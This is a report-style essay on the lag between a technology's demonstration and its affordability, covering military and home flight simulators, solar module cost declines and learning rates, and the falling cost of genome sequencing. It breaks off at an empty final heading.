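Each SIMNET station calculated its own vehicle's movements and estimated where the others were from their last known speed and direction, so no central computer had to run the battle. A station sent a correction only when its vehicle strayed too far from the position other stations would have estimated, apart from an occasional signal to show that it was still connected. The Army could therefore add stations one at a time, and ordinary telephone lines could carry the data for about 100 vehicles per site.

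In 1989 a SIMNET station cost $250,000 for a tank or armoured fighting vehicle and $500,000 for an aircraft. The Army's helicopter simulators had cost $4 million to $10 million in 1977, or about $8 million to $20 million in 1989 dollars. A SIMNET aircraft station was 16 to 41 times cheaper than those, and 60 times cheaper than the $30 million helicopter simulator then in development. The project missed its goal of 100 times cheaper on both comparisons, and its stations also did a narrower job.

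DARPA and the Army demonstrated 260 simulators at 11 sites in the United States and Europe. This roughly matches Miller's inventory for mid-1990, which lists about 270 at ten locations, with two separate facilities at Fort Knox. Cosby puts total spending over ten years at about $300 million, including research, tests and exercises. That is more than $1 million per simulator, over four times the $250,000 price of a tank station. The Army provided most of the research money, so each simulator cost it more than that price.

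In June 1987 an American platoon won the Canadian Army Trophy, a NATO tank-gunnery contest, for the first time. It had practised on a copy of the competition range in the SIMNET simulators, completing a run about every 15 minutes. The crews gave the simulators much of the credit, but one victory is not enough to establish how much the simulators helped. There is more specific evidence from a 1989 test, in which crews of a new air-defence vehicle found in the simulators that their planned way of advancing would slow the tanks they were protecting by as much as half. They changed the plan before going to an expensive test range.

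Cosby recalls that lobbyists for the large simulator manufacturers fought SIMNET and that its manager lost many hours to official investigations. He supported the project and had little sympathy for its opponents, but the companies did have a reason to resist, because a much cheaper image generator threatened their main source of income. By 1995 good image generators cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and the Army was starting to spend about $1 billion on a successor to SIMNET.

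### Home computers and a borrowed market

Flight simulation had reached home computers in January 1980, when a small company called subLogic released *Flight Simulator* for the Apple II. Bruce Artwick, who wrote it, had built a computer-generated flight display for his master's thesis with money from the US Navy's research office. The Apple II had 32 kilobytes of memory and could show six colours, so the program drew the world as bare outlines, with one runway, a bridge and a mountain. Artwick added enemy aircraft to shoot down because he worried that people would get bored, but most users preferred just to fly around.

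Microsoft released Artwick's next version for the IBM PC in late 1982, with solid colours, weather and more than twenty airports. It cost about $50, not including the computer. *The Dream of Flight* reports that flight simulators at times brought in as much as a quarter of the computer-game industry's revenue. By 1999 Microsoft's simulator had sold an estimated 21 million copies, according to Ohio State University's *Other Approaches*.

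The professional simulator industry could not have sold enough machines to make graphics that cheap. The 97 simulators on the Defense Department's list were of 24 types, or about four of each. Under Wright's law, an industry that has built only four of a machine has hardly started to reduce its cost. Game players bought graphics chips by the million, and those sales paid for the engineering.

A forecaster who looked only at the simulator industry would have missed how quickly image generation became affordable. At the 10% annual decline that General Electric's manager estimated in 1989, a $1 million image generator would have taken 77 years to fall to $300. According to the same article, a realistic view required about a million dots, redrawn 60 times a second. In 1999 the American chip maker Nvidia introduced the GeForce 256, a graphics chip for games that could fill 480 million dots a second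 at its peak, on cards that cost roughly $300. That was enough to draw each picture's million dots eight times over, which left room for overlapping objects. A professional visual system still needed other parts, such as projectors and accurate maps, but its core calculation had become affordable in ten years.

### Several lags for one capability

Airline simulators stayed expensive even as computer graphics got cheaper, because regulators decide what an airline can use. By 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved simulators with computer-generated views for all of a pilot's training on a new type of airliner, with no flying in the real aircraft. Today the two highest grades of simulator in the United States must have a platform that moves in six directions, despite the doubts about motion in the 1970s. A new airliner simulator of this kind still costs roughly $10 million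 or more, about the same after inflation as the 1959 price of $1 million.

Regulators accept simpler machines for smaller parts of pilot training. A student can count up to 10 hours on an approved desktop trainer towards the 40 hours of instrument time needed for an American instrument rating, but a game on an ordinary home computer earns no credit. Virtual-reality headsets, which replace the projectors and screens, are also gradually gaining approval. The European regulator approved its first virtual-reality trainer, for a light helicopter, in 2021, and the FAA approved one for another helicopter in 2024. Both belong to a category below the full-flight simulator.

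| Buyer | What the simulator had to do | Demonstration | Affordable by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air forces | Teach instrument flying, with no outside view | 1929 | About 1935 | 6 years |
| Airlines | Replace flying time, with a computer-generated view that regulators accept | 1964 | 1980 | At most 16 years |
| Home users | Show a crude view that responds to the controls | 1964 | 1980 | 16 years |
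| US Army | Let tank crews practise fighting together | 1964 | 1990 | 26 years |

The last three lags start from the same NASA machine, but the buyers needed different things from it. Airlines could pay millions of dollars because their alternative was flying an airliner without passengers. Hobbyists could pay very little, but they accepted a bridge and a mountain in outline, so they had an affordable simulator at about the same time as the airlines. The Army had far more money than any hobbyist but waited longer, because it needed hundreds of linked machines with scenery detailed enough to conceal a tank. Households still can't afford a simulator of the standard an airline must use.

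## Solar power, from the 1954 silicon cell to cheap electricity

On 25 April 1954, Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, showed reporters a toy Ferris wheel running on the first watt of silicon solar cells, according to the historian John Perlin. Each cell is a thin slice of silicon with impurities that create an electric field. Light knocks electrons loose, and the field pushes them in one direction as a current. Bell's cells converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity, which was the target for powering telephone equipment, according to SPIE's *Gerald Pearson*, a profile of one of the inventors. Pearson's colleague Daryl Chapin calculated that an ideal silicon cell could reach 23%. Bell's scientists expected ordinary engineering to raise the efficiency to 10%, according to a 1954 news item reprinted in Scientific American's *Celebrating the birth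 of the solar cell*.

Bell's cells cost $286 per watt, according to PowerPulse's *On Earth Day April 22 You Can Also Celebrate Sun Day*. A watt of cells in a sunny place produces about 1.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, or 30 kWh over 20 years. Even with free installation and no interest, the electricity would have cost about $9.50 per kWh. Stone (1993), in *Photovoltaics*, estimated that solar could supply bulk power once its price fell to 10 cents per kWh, which is about 2 cents in 1954 money, so Bell's cells were about 500 times too expensive.

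### The buyers who paid early

Satellites were the first important market for solar cells. Vanguard 1, launched in March 1958, was the first satellite to carry them, according to ETHW's *Milestone-Nomination:First Practical Photovoltaic Solar Cell*. A satellite's battery soon runs flat and nobody can replace it, so satellite builders cared much more about reliability than about the price per watt. They still bought 96% of solar modules (panels of cells wired together) in 1974, according to Nemet (2005), *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*.

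The first serious customers on the ground were far from a power line. Our World in Data's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* lists lighthouses, remote railway crossings and vaccine refrigerators among the uses of the 1970s. By 1979, customers on the ground were buying 64% of modules. They accepted much lower quality than the space industry did. Some of their earliest modules contained cells that the space industry had rejected, and in the mid-1970s a typical module lasted between six months and two years.

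Small electronics could use solar cells despite their high price per watt because the devices needed so little power. Solaris' *History of solar energy*, a retailer's account, reports that toys and radios used solar cells as early as 1956, when a one-watt cell cost $300. Pocket calculators followed in the late 1970s. In 1980, cells cost about $30 per watt, so a hundredth of a watt cost 30 cents.

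Rooftops were a much larger market, but building owners could already buy cheaper electricity from the grid. Governments subsidized the difference, beginning with Japan in 1980. Many later used feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owner a high price for each unit of solar electricity. Large solar power stations also relied on subsidies at first, then became the main market as prices fell.

| Year | Important buyers | Module price per watt, 2019 dollars | Cumulative capacity |
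|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Toys and radios, then satellites | $1,865 | |
| 1976 | Satellites and remote equipment | $106 | 0.3 megawatts (MW) |
| 1980 | Remote equipment and small electronics | $31 (cost) | |
| 2001 | Subsidised roofs | $4.40 (cost) | Under 3.1 gigawatts (GW) |
| 2012 | Subsidised roofs and power stations | $1.17 (cost) | Just over 100 GW |
| 2019 | Power stations and roofs | $0.38 | 579 GW |
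| 2025 | Power stations and roofs | $0.07 | 2,973 GW |

The prices for 1956, 1976 and 2019 are from Our World in Data. The 1956 figure is uncertain, since Solaris' $300 would be about $2,800 in 2019 dollars. The manufacturing costs for 1980, 2001 and 2012 are from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). The latest price is from ITRPV (2026), an annual solar industry roadmap, which gives it as $0.09 in 2025 dollars. The latest capacity is from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (IEA PVPS, 2026), a survey by an international solar research programme.

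The early markets were tiny, but under Wright's law cost falls with each doubling of cumulative capacity, however few panels that doubling takes. Cumulative capacity doubled about 23 times between 1976 and 2025. The first 13 doublings brought it to 3.1 GW by the end of 2003, about a thousandth of today's total. A market of a few thousand lighthouses can therefore greatly reduce a technology's cost, provided that production starts from almost nothing.

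### The learning rate from two points

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives exact figures for 1976 and 2019, from which the learning rate follows in four steps:

doublings of capacity = log₂(578,553 MW / 0.3 MW) = 20.9

total fall in price = $106.09 / $0.377 = a factor of 281

fall per doubling = 281^(1/20.9) = a factor of 1.31

learning rate = 1 − 1/1.31 = 23.7%

Our World in Data gets 19.3% from the same figures because it mistakenly uses the 0.31 in the third step as Wright's exponent, which should be 0.39. Extending the calculation to 2025 gives 27%. ITRPV gets 26% by fitting a line through all the years since 1976, and the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute, gives 26.7%.

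Some of this decline was not technical progress. Between 1975 and 1979 the average module price fell by a factor of three, or $49 per watt in 2002 dollars. Nemet tested seven technical factors, such as efficiency and the price of silicon, and they explained only $22 of the fall. Over those years the typical customer changed from a satellite builder to someone who needed power in a remote place. Satellite modules cost more than twice as much per watt, partly because they had to work for 20 years without maintenance and fit into a rocket. Their buyers may also have been willing to pay a larger markup. Nemet calculates that the change of customer could account for another $22 of the remaining $27. The average quality of solar modules fell along with their price, whereas mobile phones improved in ways that their average prices did not show.

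The latest prices are also misleading, because manufacturers have been selling modules at a loss. Factories could make about 1,460 GW of modules a year at the end of 2025, but shipped only 706 GW that year. Module prices in China fell by more than 60% from early 2023, and IEA PVPS puts manufacturers' losses since early 2024 at almost $5 billion. ITRPV's learning rate rose from 24.9% to 26% over its last two editions, partly because it includes price cuts that came from selling at a loss. In 2025, after the Chinese government intervened in the market, the price rose by about 9%.

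### What made modules cheaper

A learning rate measures the fall in cost without explaining it. Kavlak and colleagues explain it by writing the cost of a module as an equation and working out how much each part contributed. In simplified form, the equation is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs, per wafer) / (watts per wafer × yield)

A wafer is the slice of silicon made into one cell, and the yield is the share of output that works. Better efficiency means more watts per wafer, so it lowers every part of the cost per watt. Plant costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. In the model, they are assumed to fall by about 46% per wafer when a factory becomes ten times larger.

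Many things improved together, so changing one variable at a time gives shares that don't add up to the total fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues instead multiply a typical cost for the period by the logarithm of the ratio by which each variable improved. Efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. The typical cost over those years, an average suited to quantities that fall by percentages, was $12.30 per watt in 2015 dollars. Multiplying this by ln(13/8) (0.486) gives a saving of about $6 per watt, which is 24% of the total fall of $25.

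| Source of the saving | Share, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 |

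Before 2001, no single improvement dominated, which may be why the cost fell so steadily. Manufacturers thinned wafers from 500 micrometres to 300, wasted less silicon in sawing them, and raised the yield from 75% to 86%. After 2001, factory size mattered most. A typical factory produced 13 MW of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 MW in 2012.

Larger factories account for only 11% of the saving over the whole period, but that figure understates their importance for a forecaster. It is measured in dollars, and most of the dollar savings came while solar was still far too expensive to compete with the grid. The fall from $4.08 to $1.08, which brought solar close to competing, was only a ninth of the total in dollars but about 40% in percentage terms. Weighting each period by its percentage fall raises the share of larger factories to about 19%.

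The share of the fall in cost attributed to each cause also depends on how the modeller treats scale. For 1980 to 2001, Nemet attributes 43% of the fall to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attribute 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs fell as factories grew, but Kavlak and colleagues excluded the cost of materials, which made up more than two-thirds of the total in 1980. Their assumption seems more realistic, though large buyers do get discounts on glass and aluminium. When Kavlak and colleagues group the causes more broadly, they count half of the saving on such materials as an effect of scale.

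Under that broader grouping, research and development produced 59% of the saving between 1980 and 2012, economies of scale 22%, and learning by doing 7%. Learning by doing means small improvements from repeating the same factory work, which was Wright's original explanation for his law. Nemet also found that its effect was weak. Companies that sold cells made only six of the 16 record-setting advances in cell efficiency after 1980. Universities and government laboratories, which had almost no production experience, made the other ten. Wright's law described the price of solar modules well, even though its usual explanation accounts for little of the decline.

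### Did subsidies cause the fall?

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to create a market for solar produced about 60% of the fall in its cost from 1980 to 2012. They attribute 29% of the fall to economies of scale and learning by doing, and 59% to research. They credit the policies with all of the first share and with half of the second, because they guess that private research produced half of the gains from research, based on roughly equal public and private spending. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would be about a third.

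This method counts all market growth as an effect of policy, including sales to lighthouses and calculator makers that needed no subsidy. It also doesn't include an estimate of what would have happened without the policies. The 60% is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the subsidies' contribution, although their share was probably higher after 2001, when larger factories mattered most.

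Solar also benefited from another industry, as flight simulators did from computer games. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon wafers that chip makers had rejected, and they borrowed methods for growing and cutting crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that outside industries contributed up to 23% of the cost saving. The subsidised solar boom then outgrew the supply of rejected wafers. Around 2006, the solar industry's demand for silicon overtook that of chip makers. The price of silicon surged until new factories opened, which made modules more expensive for a few years.

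A study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, cited by Our World in Data, supports the idea that demand can lower costs. It examined American military production in the Second World War, when the war set demand regardless of price. Costs fell quickly as production soared, and more slowly once it shrank. Weapons made under wartime contracts are very different from solar panels, though, so falling prices could still have caused the growth in demand for solar.

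The amount of money required is a better argument for the importance of subsidies. If modules become competitive at $0.43 per watt in 2019 dollars, and prices follow the 23.7% learning rate exactly from 1976, buyers have to pay a total of about $113 billion above the competitive price before modules reach it. Only about $13 billion of this comes before capacity reaches 3.1 GW, because later buyers pay a smaller premium on many more panels. Buyers who needed power for satellites and remote equipment could cover much of the first $13 billion, but they could not have covered the other $100 billion, and no other group had a reason to pay it without subsidies.

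Research came before the subsidies and made them affordable. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, an Imperial College working paper, describes the same order, with support for research followed by support for deployment. In comments reproduced in I-Connect007's *Explaining the Plummeting Cost of Solar Power*, Nemet said that growing demand mattered most, and credited policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China. Subsidies probably did not cause most of the fall in cost before 2001, but without them solar would have become competitive with the grid much later.

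### Forecasts and what happened

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curves from the 1970s | A faster fall in price than occurred | Too optimistic |
| Median of 34 energy studies, reviewed in 2002 | 6,000 GW by mid-century | About 2030 at the current pace |
| Nemet, 2005, with a 26% learning rate | $0.30 per watt in 2039 | By 2019 |
| Nemet, 2005, with a 17% learning rate | $0.30 per watt in 2067 | By 2019 |
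| BloombergNEF, 2025 | $35 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2025 | $39 |

Nemet gave the dates 2039 and 2067 to show how much the answer depends on which survey of prices the learning rate comes from, not as firm predictions. His $0.30 was a mid-range estimate of the price at which solar could compete ($0.43 in 2019 dollars). The actual price was $0.38 by 2019, so even the earlier date was 20 years too late.

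The main problem was the assumed growth rate, not the learning rate. Nemet assumed that the industry would grow by 15% a year, in line with its lower historical rates, although he noted that it had recently grown by more than 30%. Capacity actually grew by about 39% a year from 2003 to 2019. His calculation starts from the 2001 module price, about $3.70 in the same dollars as his target. With 39% growth and a 26% learning rate, modules reach the target in 2019. With the same growth and a 17% learning rate, they reach it in about 2030, still far earlier than 2067.

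This also explains why forecasts of capacity were too low. Cheaper modules attracted more buyers and made subsidies easier to afford, and the extra sales lowered module prices further. A forecaster who fixes the growth rate in advance leaves out this feedback. The 34 studies were mostly scenarios of the energy system under various policies rather than strict forecasts, but half of them had less solar in 2050 than the world will probably have in about four years.

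A cruder method would have worked better in this case. Between 1956 and 1976 the price fell by about 13% a year. Extending that Moore-type decline from 1976 would have predicted that the price would reach $0.38 in 2015, four years before it did. Using Solaris' higher 1956 price instead gives 2010. These predictions are made in hindsight from two data points, for a technology already known to have succeeded, so they provide little evidence about how reliable the method is.

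Forecasts have sometimes been too optimistic. Nemet notes that learning curves from the 1970s overestimated how fast costs would fall, because progress slowed around 1980. More recently, the research firm BloombergNEF expected solar electricity to become cheaper in 2025, but its cost rose by 6%, according to PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw ‘anomalous’ 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026). PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity 2025 exceeds 3TW cumulative capacity* reports that the trade body SolarPower Europe has cut its forecast of capacity in 2030 from 7,100 GW to 6,600 GW and expects fewer installations in 2026 than in 2025.

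### Cheap panels and the price of electricity

By 2025 the module had become a small part of the cost of a solar power station. A large plant cost $691 per kilowatt to build in 2024, down 87% since 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2025). At the 2025 price, the modules for such a plant would cost about $90 per kilowatt, or 13% of the total. The rest pays for inverters (which convert the current for the grid), frames, cables, land, labour and permits. pv magazine reports that modules and inverters accounted for 60% of the fall in construction costs between 2010 and 2024, but cheaper modules can now reduce the total only slightly.

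Analysts compare power stations by the levelised cost of electricity, the price at which a plant breaks even over its life. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports a world average of $44 per MWh for new solar plants in 2025. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* gives $65 for Germany. German buyers can import modules from the world market, so weaker sunlight and local costs must explain most of the difference. In the United States the cost rose from $59 to $70 in 2024, even though modules were getting cheaper. PV Tech attributes the increase to slow permits, delays in connecting to the grid and higher prices for other equipment.

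Interest rates affect the cost of solar electricity more than module prices do. A plant that costs $691 per kilowatt to build, runs for 25 years and produces 1,500 kWh per kilowatt each year has to earn about $33 per MWh to repay its construction cost at 5% interest, and $51 at 10%. Free modules would save only about $4 per MWh at the lower rate. Dardour and colleagues say that in many markets the cost of capital now holds solar back more than the technology does.

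The cost of solar electricity rose slightly in 2025, which a forecaster relying on the recent trend would not have predicted. Our World in Data calculated that the cost fell by 36% with each doubling of capacity during the 2010s. At that rate, the 31% growth in world capacity in 2025 should have cut the cost by 16%. But cheaper modules had brought the cost close to a floor set by construction and finance, much as the price of coal limited what more efficient power stations could save.

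The levelised cost also leaves out the cost of supplying electricity after dark. Solar could meet about 10.5% of world electricity demand by the end of 2025, and up to 30% in some countries. At these levels, so many plants produce at the same time that prices can fall below zero at midday and grid operators order some plants to switch off. IEA PVPS finds that permits, grid connections and the risk of negative prices and forced shutdowns now limit new projects in a growing number of countries.

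Batteries are solving part of this problem and are still getting cheaper quickly. A large battery that can discharge for four hours cost about $140 per kWh of storage in 2025, almost 30% less than a year earlier. In very sunny places, solar plants with enough storage to run around the clock produced electricity for $54 to $82 per MWh, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). New coal plants in China cost $70 to $85 per MWh, and new gas plants more than $100. The solar figures are for the best sites, so they do not show that round-the-clock solar is affordable in Germany.

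### From four years to more than sixty

In 2009, solar electricity cost $359 per MWh and electricity from new coal plants cost $111, both without subsidies. By 2019, the cost of solar had fallen by 89%, to about $40, while the cost of coal had hardly changed. If the cost of solar fell by the same percentage each year, it matched that of coal in about 2014.

| Buyer | Threshold | Year crossed | Lag from 1954 |
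|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite builders | Worth buying to keep a satellite working after its battery runs flat | 1958 | 4 years |
| Owners of remote equipment | Cheaper than a power line or regular deliveries of fuel | About 1976 | 22 years |
| Power companies, daytime supply | No dearer than electricity from a new coal plant, without subsidy or storage | About 2014 | 60 years |
| Power companies in very sunny places, constant supply | Solar and batteries cheaper than a new gas plant | By 2025 | At most 71 years |

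The date when solar became affordable for remote equipment is the least certain, because the alternative to solar differed from site to site. Solar could be worth buying for an island lighthouse years before it was for a railway crossing a mile from the nearest power line.

Solar power took 60 years to become affordable for daytime grid use, which is long even for an energy technology. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* by Gross, Hanna and colleagues found that energy technologies took from 20 to almost 70 years to get from invention to wide use. Solar's price fell quickly, by roughly 13% a year over six decades. It still took so long mainly because it started several hundred times too expensive and had to compete with grid electricity that was already cheap.

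## Genome sequencing, from the Human Genome Project to the $100 genome

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is made of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and one copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of them. Sequencing means working out their order. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, produced a draft of the human sequence in June 2000 and a finished version in 2003. Almost all human genomes sequenced today are drafts by the project's standards, so the lag from demonstration to affordable use starts in 2000.

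### The first genome and the second

The Sanger Institute, a British genome centre that worked on the Human Genome Project, puts the cost of the first genome at around $3 billion. The United States spent roughly that much, $2.7 billion, on the whole project, which also included new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the draft sequence cost $300 million worldwide and finishing it cost another $150 million. Including the earlier work of mapping the chromosomes, the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

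The institute estimated in 2003 that sequencing a second genome of the same kind would cost about $50 million, because the laboratories, methods and trained staff were already in place. A forecaster who starts from the project's $2.7 billion therefore overstates the later fall in cost by a factor of 54.

### Three rates of decline

From 2001 to 2022, NHGRI tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funded. Wetterstrand compiled the figures and, with LoTempio, describes them in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The final figure was $525, according to Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

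| Period | Cost per genome | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 22% |

Before 2008, sequencing costs fell slightly faster than 29% a year, the rate at which a cost halves every two years. They fell steeply from 2008 to 2011, including a 95% drop in the first year, and then fell more slowly than 29% a year.

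These are estimates for a standard genome, since the centres mostly sequenced other species until 2009. The institute calculated them as

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

where coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. In October 2007, a million bases cost $397 and the coverage was 6, which gives $7.1 million. The costs include labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, but not quality control or interpreting the results.

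During 2008 the institute raised the assumed coverage from 6 to 30, because its new machines read shorter pieces of DNA. The cost of a genome therefore fell less than the cost of raw data between October 2007 and October 2011, 920-fold compared with about 4,600-fold. One part of the job had become easier, because laboratories could match the short pieces to the reference sequence that the Human Genome Project had already paid for, instead of assembling each genome from scratch.

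### How the new machines changed the cost

The British biochemist Frederick Sanger published the older method in 1977. A laboratory breaks the DNA into pieces and copies each piece many times in a solution that includes a few modified bases. A copy stops growing when a modified base joins it, so the result is a mixture of copies of every length. Each of the four kinds of modified base carries a different dye, and the colour of a copy identifies its last base. An electric field pulls the mixture through a thin tube, shortest copies first, and a detector records the colours in order.

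Each piece yields a read of 500 to 600 bases, so covering a human genome six times takes about 33 million reads. Every read needs its own reaction and its own pass through a tube. Automation made each step cheaper, but sequencing twice as many bases still cost nearly twice as much.

Massively parallel sequencing reads many pieces of DNA at once. In the version that came to dominate, the machine fixes millions of pieces to a glass surface and copies each one in place to make a visible cluster. It then adds a single dyed base to every cluster, photographs the surface, removes the dye and repeats the cycle. Reads are only 75 to 150 bases long, so 30-fold coverage takes roughly a billion of them. But each round of chemicals and photography reads a base from every cluster, so manufacturers can lower the cost per base by packing the clusters more tightly.

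A laboratory now pays mainly for each sequencing run, whether or not it has enough samples to fill it. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) compared the prices of flow cells, the disposable slides on which sequencing happens. The flow cells for one cancer patient cost €2,060 on the largest machine considered and €65,500 on a benchtop model. Only laboratories with many samples can therefore get the lowest prices.

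### What a forecaster could have known in 2006

By October 2006, the cost of sequencing a genome had fallen 35% a year for five years, to $10.5 million. At that rate, it would have reached $100,000 in 2017 and $1,000 in 2028. The institute's costs reached those levels in 2009 and 2019.

But a forecaster had good reason to distrust the trend. *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), a call for grant applications from the US National Institutes of Health, put a realistic lower limit of about $5 million on the cost of the existing method. Falling 35% a year, the cost would have reached that limit in mid-2008. Soon after that, the decline would stall unless a different method took over.

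Different methods were already on the market. 454 Life Sciences introduced a massively parallel machine in 2005, and Solexa, which became part of the American company Illumina, followed in 2006. The institute's cost series did not include such machines until January 2008, when its centres moved their production to them, more than two years after customers could first buy one.

The institute had also published cost targets. In October 2004 it announced $38 million in grants, including $7 million for 454 (NHGRI, 2004). Eleven teams were to develop machines that could sequence a genome for about $100,000 within five years, and seven groups were to work towards $1,000, which the institute thought might take ten years. The first target was met on time: the cost was $70,333 in October 2009. The second took about five years longer than the institute had estimated.

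Funding agencies sometimes set goals that nobody meets, so their targets should not be treated as forecasts. NIH correctly expected short-read machines, which build up copies of DNA base by base, to cut sequencing costs a hundredfold. For the next hundredfold reduction, its leading example was nanopore sequencing, which reads a DNA strand as it passes through a tiny hole. But the first commercial nanopore machine did not arrive until 2015, and short-read machines delivered both reductions.

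The grants probably helped more by supporting many approaches than by picking the eventual winner, since Solexa was not on the 2004 list. Schloss says in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the programme helped fund versions of virtually all current commercial methods. He ran the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, but Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, also credit the institute with seeding much of the progress.

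In 2006 there was therefore good evidence that the cost would fall a hundredfold by about 2009, and much weaker evidence for a further hundredfold fall after that. In 2008, scientists reported sequencing the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, for under $1 million. Specialists were still unsure how soon cheap genomes would arrive. *Computational Challenges of Personal Genomics* reported that at least nine companies were competing to produce a $1,000 genome, but that success might still be several years away.

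### Why progress slowed, and the new competition

Between April 2012 and October 2014, the cost of a genome fell by only 3%, from $5,901 to $5,731. Illumina dominated the market by then, and the institute stopped collecting data on two rival systems in 2013. In mid-2015 the cost fell by two-thirds in three months, to $1,363, as centres adopted Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the new system's chemistry was largely unchanged, and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel.

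Weak competition is a plausible reason for the slowdown. Most of a laboratory's sequencing cost goes to its supplier, and a supplier with few rivals, such as Illumina, has little reason to cut prices. But this evidence is circumstantial, because it doesn't separate Illumina's profit margin from its production costs.

Slower growth in output offers another explanation. The institute also published its centres' cumulative output, from which one can calculate a learning rate for raw sequence data:

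| Period | Doublings of cumulative output | Doublings per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2007 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 2007 to 2011 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 58% |
| 2011 to 2022 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 40% |

By this measure, the centres learned as quickly after 2011 as before 2008, and costs fell more slowly in the later period because output took longer to double. The close match between the two learning rates may be partly luck. The figures leave out other laboratories, whose output probably grew faster after 2011, so the industry's overall learning rate was probably lower in those years.

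Wright's law would still not have predicted the break in the cost trend. At a 40% learning rate, the growth in output from 2007 to 2011 implies a 140-fold fall in the cost of raw data, about a thirtieth of the actual fall. A forecaster who knew how fast production would grow could have come close to the right price for solar power, but for sequencing would also have needed to know that the method would change.

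Serious competition returned in 2022, when the American start-up Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Ultima promised to sequence a billion bases for $1, compared with $5 for Element Biosciences and $20 on Illumina's mid-sized NextSeq. Illumina then lowered its price to about $200 per genome with the larger NovaSeq X. In February 2026, Element announced a benchtop machine that it says can sequence a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe-to-Toe with Gene-Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026).

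The cheaper genomes may be of lower quality. Science's *A $100 genome?* (2022) reported that the computational biologist Lior Pachter found errors in Ultima's data where one base occurred just three times in a row. Illumina later published a comparison in which its machine was more accurate than Ultima's, though it had an obvious interest in that result.

### What a $100 genome leaves out

Ultima's $100 covered only reagents, the chemicals that the machine uses up. It excluded labour, sample preparation, later analysis and the machine itself. Including more of the work raises the figure quickly:

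| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reagents for one genome, as announced by Ultima in 2022 | $100 |
| One genome on a fully used NovaSeq X | $200 |
| One genome at NHGRI's centres in 2022, with labour and machines | $525 |
| One clinical genome, with interpretation | About $3,400 |
| One German cancer patient, at a laboratory with 2,000 cases a year | €3,860 |
| One German cancer patient, at a laboratory with 300 cases a year | €7,611 |
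| One British patient with a rare disease, plus both parents | £7,050 |

The $3,400 estimate is from *Next-Generation Sequencing in Infectious-Disease Diagnostics*. The German figures, from Altbürger and colleagues, cover a tumour genome, a healthy genome for comparison and a test of which genes are active in the tumour. They exclude rent, energy, obtaining the patient's consent and the meetings where doctors discuss treatment.

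*The complete costs of genome sequencing* (Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) priced every step at a National Health Service laboratory in Oxford in 2016 and 2017. A cancer patient's two genomes cost £6,841. Sequencing accounted for 76% of the cost before overheads, so cheaper reagents would have reduced the total considerably. Analysing each cancer case also took a scientist more than 15 hours.

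Cheaper sequencing now matters less to a small laboratory than to a large one. If flow cells were free, the German laboratory's costs would fall by only 27% at 300 cases a year, because most of its money goes on staff, equipment and computing. At 2,000 cases a year, they would fall by 53%.

The machine is also expensive for a small laboratory. Ultima Genomics' 2026 instruments start at $850,000. A laboratory that sequenced 400 genomes a year for five years would pay at least $425 per genome for the machine alone, over four times the advertised cost of the reagents. At 20,000 genomes a year, the machine would add less than $10 per genome.

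Patients may also need counselling before or after the test. A cost study, *Should Scotland provide genome-wide sequencing for the diagnosis of rare developmental disorders?*, put an appointment with a genetics consultant at £396.

The full cost has fallen much less than the headline price. The Oxford laboratory's £6,841 was worth roughly €7,900 at the time. On similar assumptions about overheads and staffing, the German laboratory's cost with 300 cases a year is about €6,300, a fifth less, though its test also reads the tumour more thoroughly. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 130 studies and concluded that sequencing costs had fallen more slowly than many people expected. However, the most recent detailed genome costs in the review were from 2019, before machines could sequence a genome for $200.

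### Who uses it now

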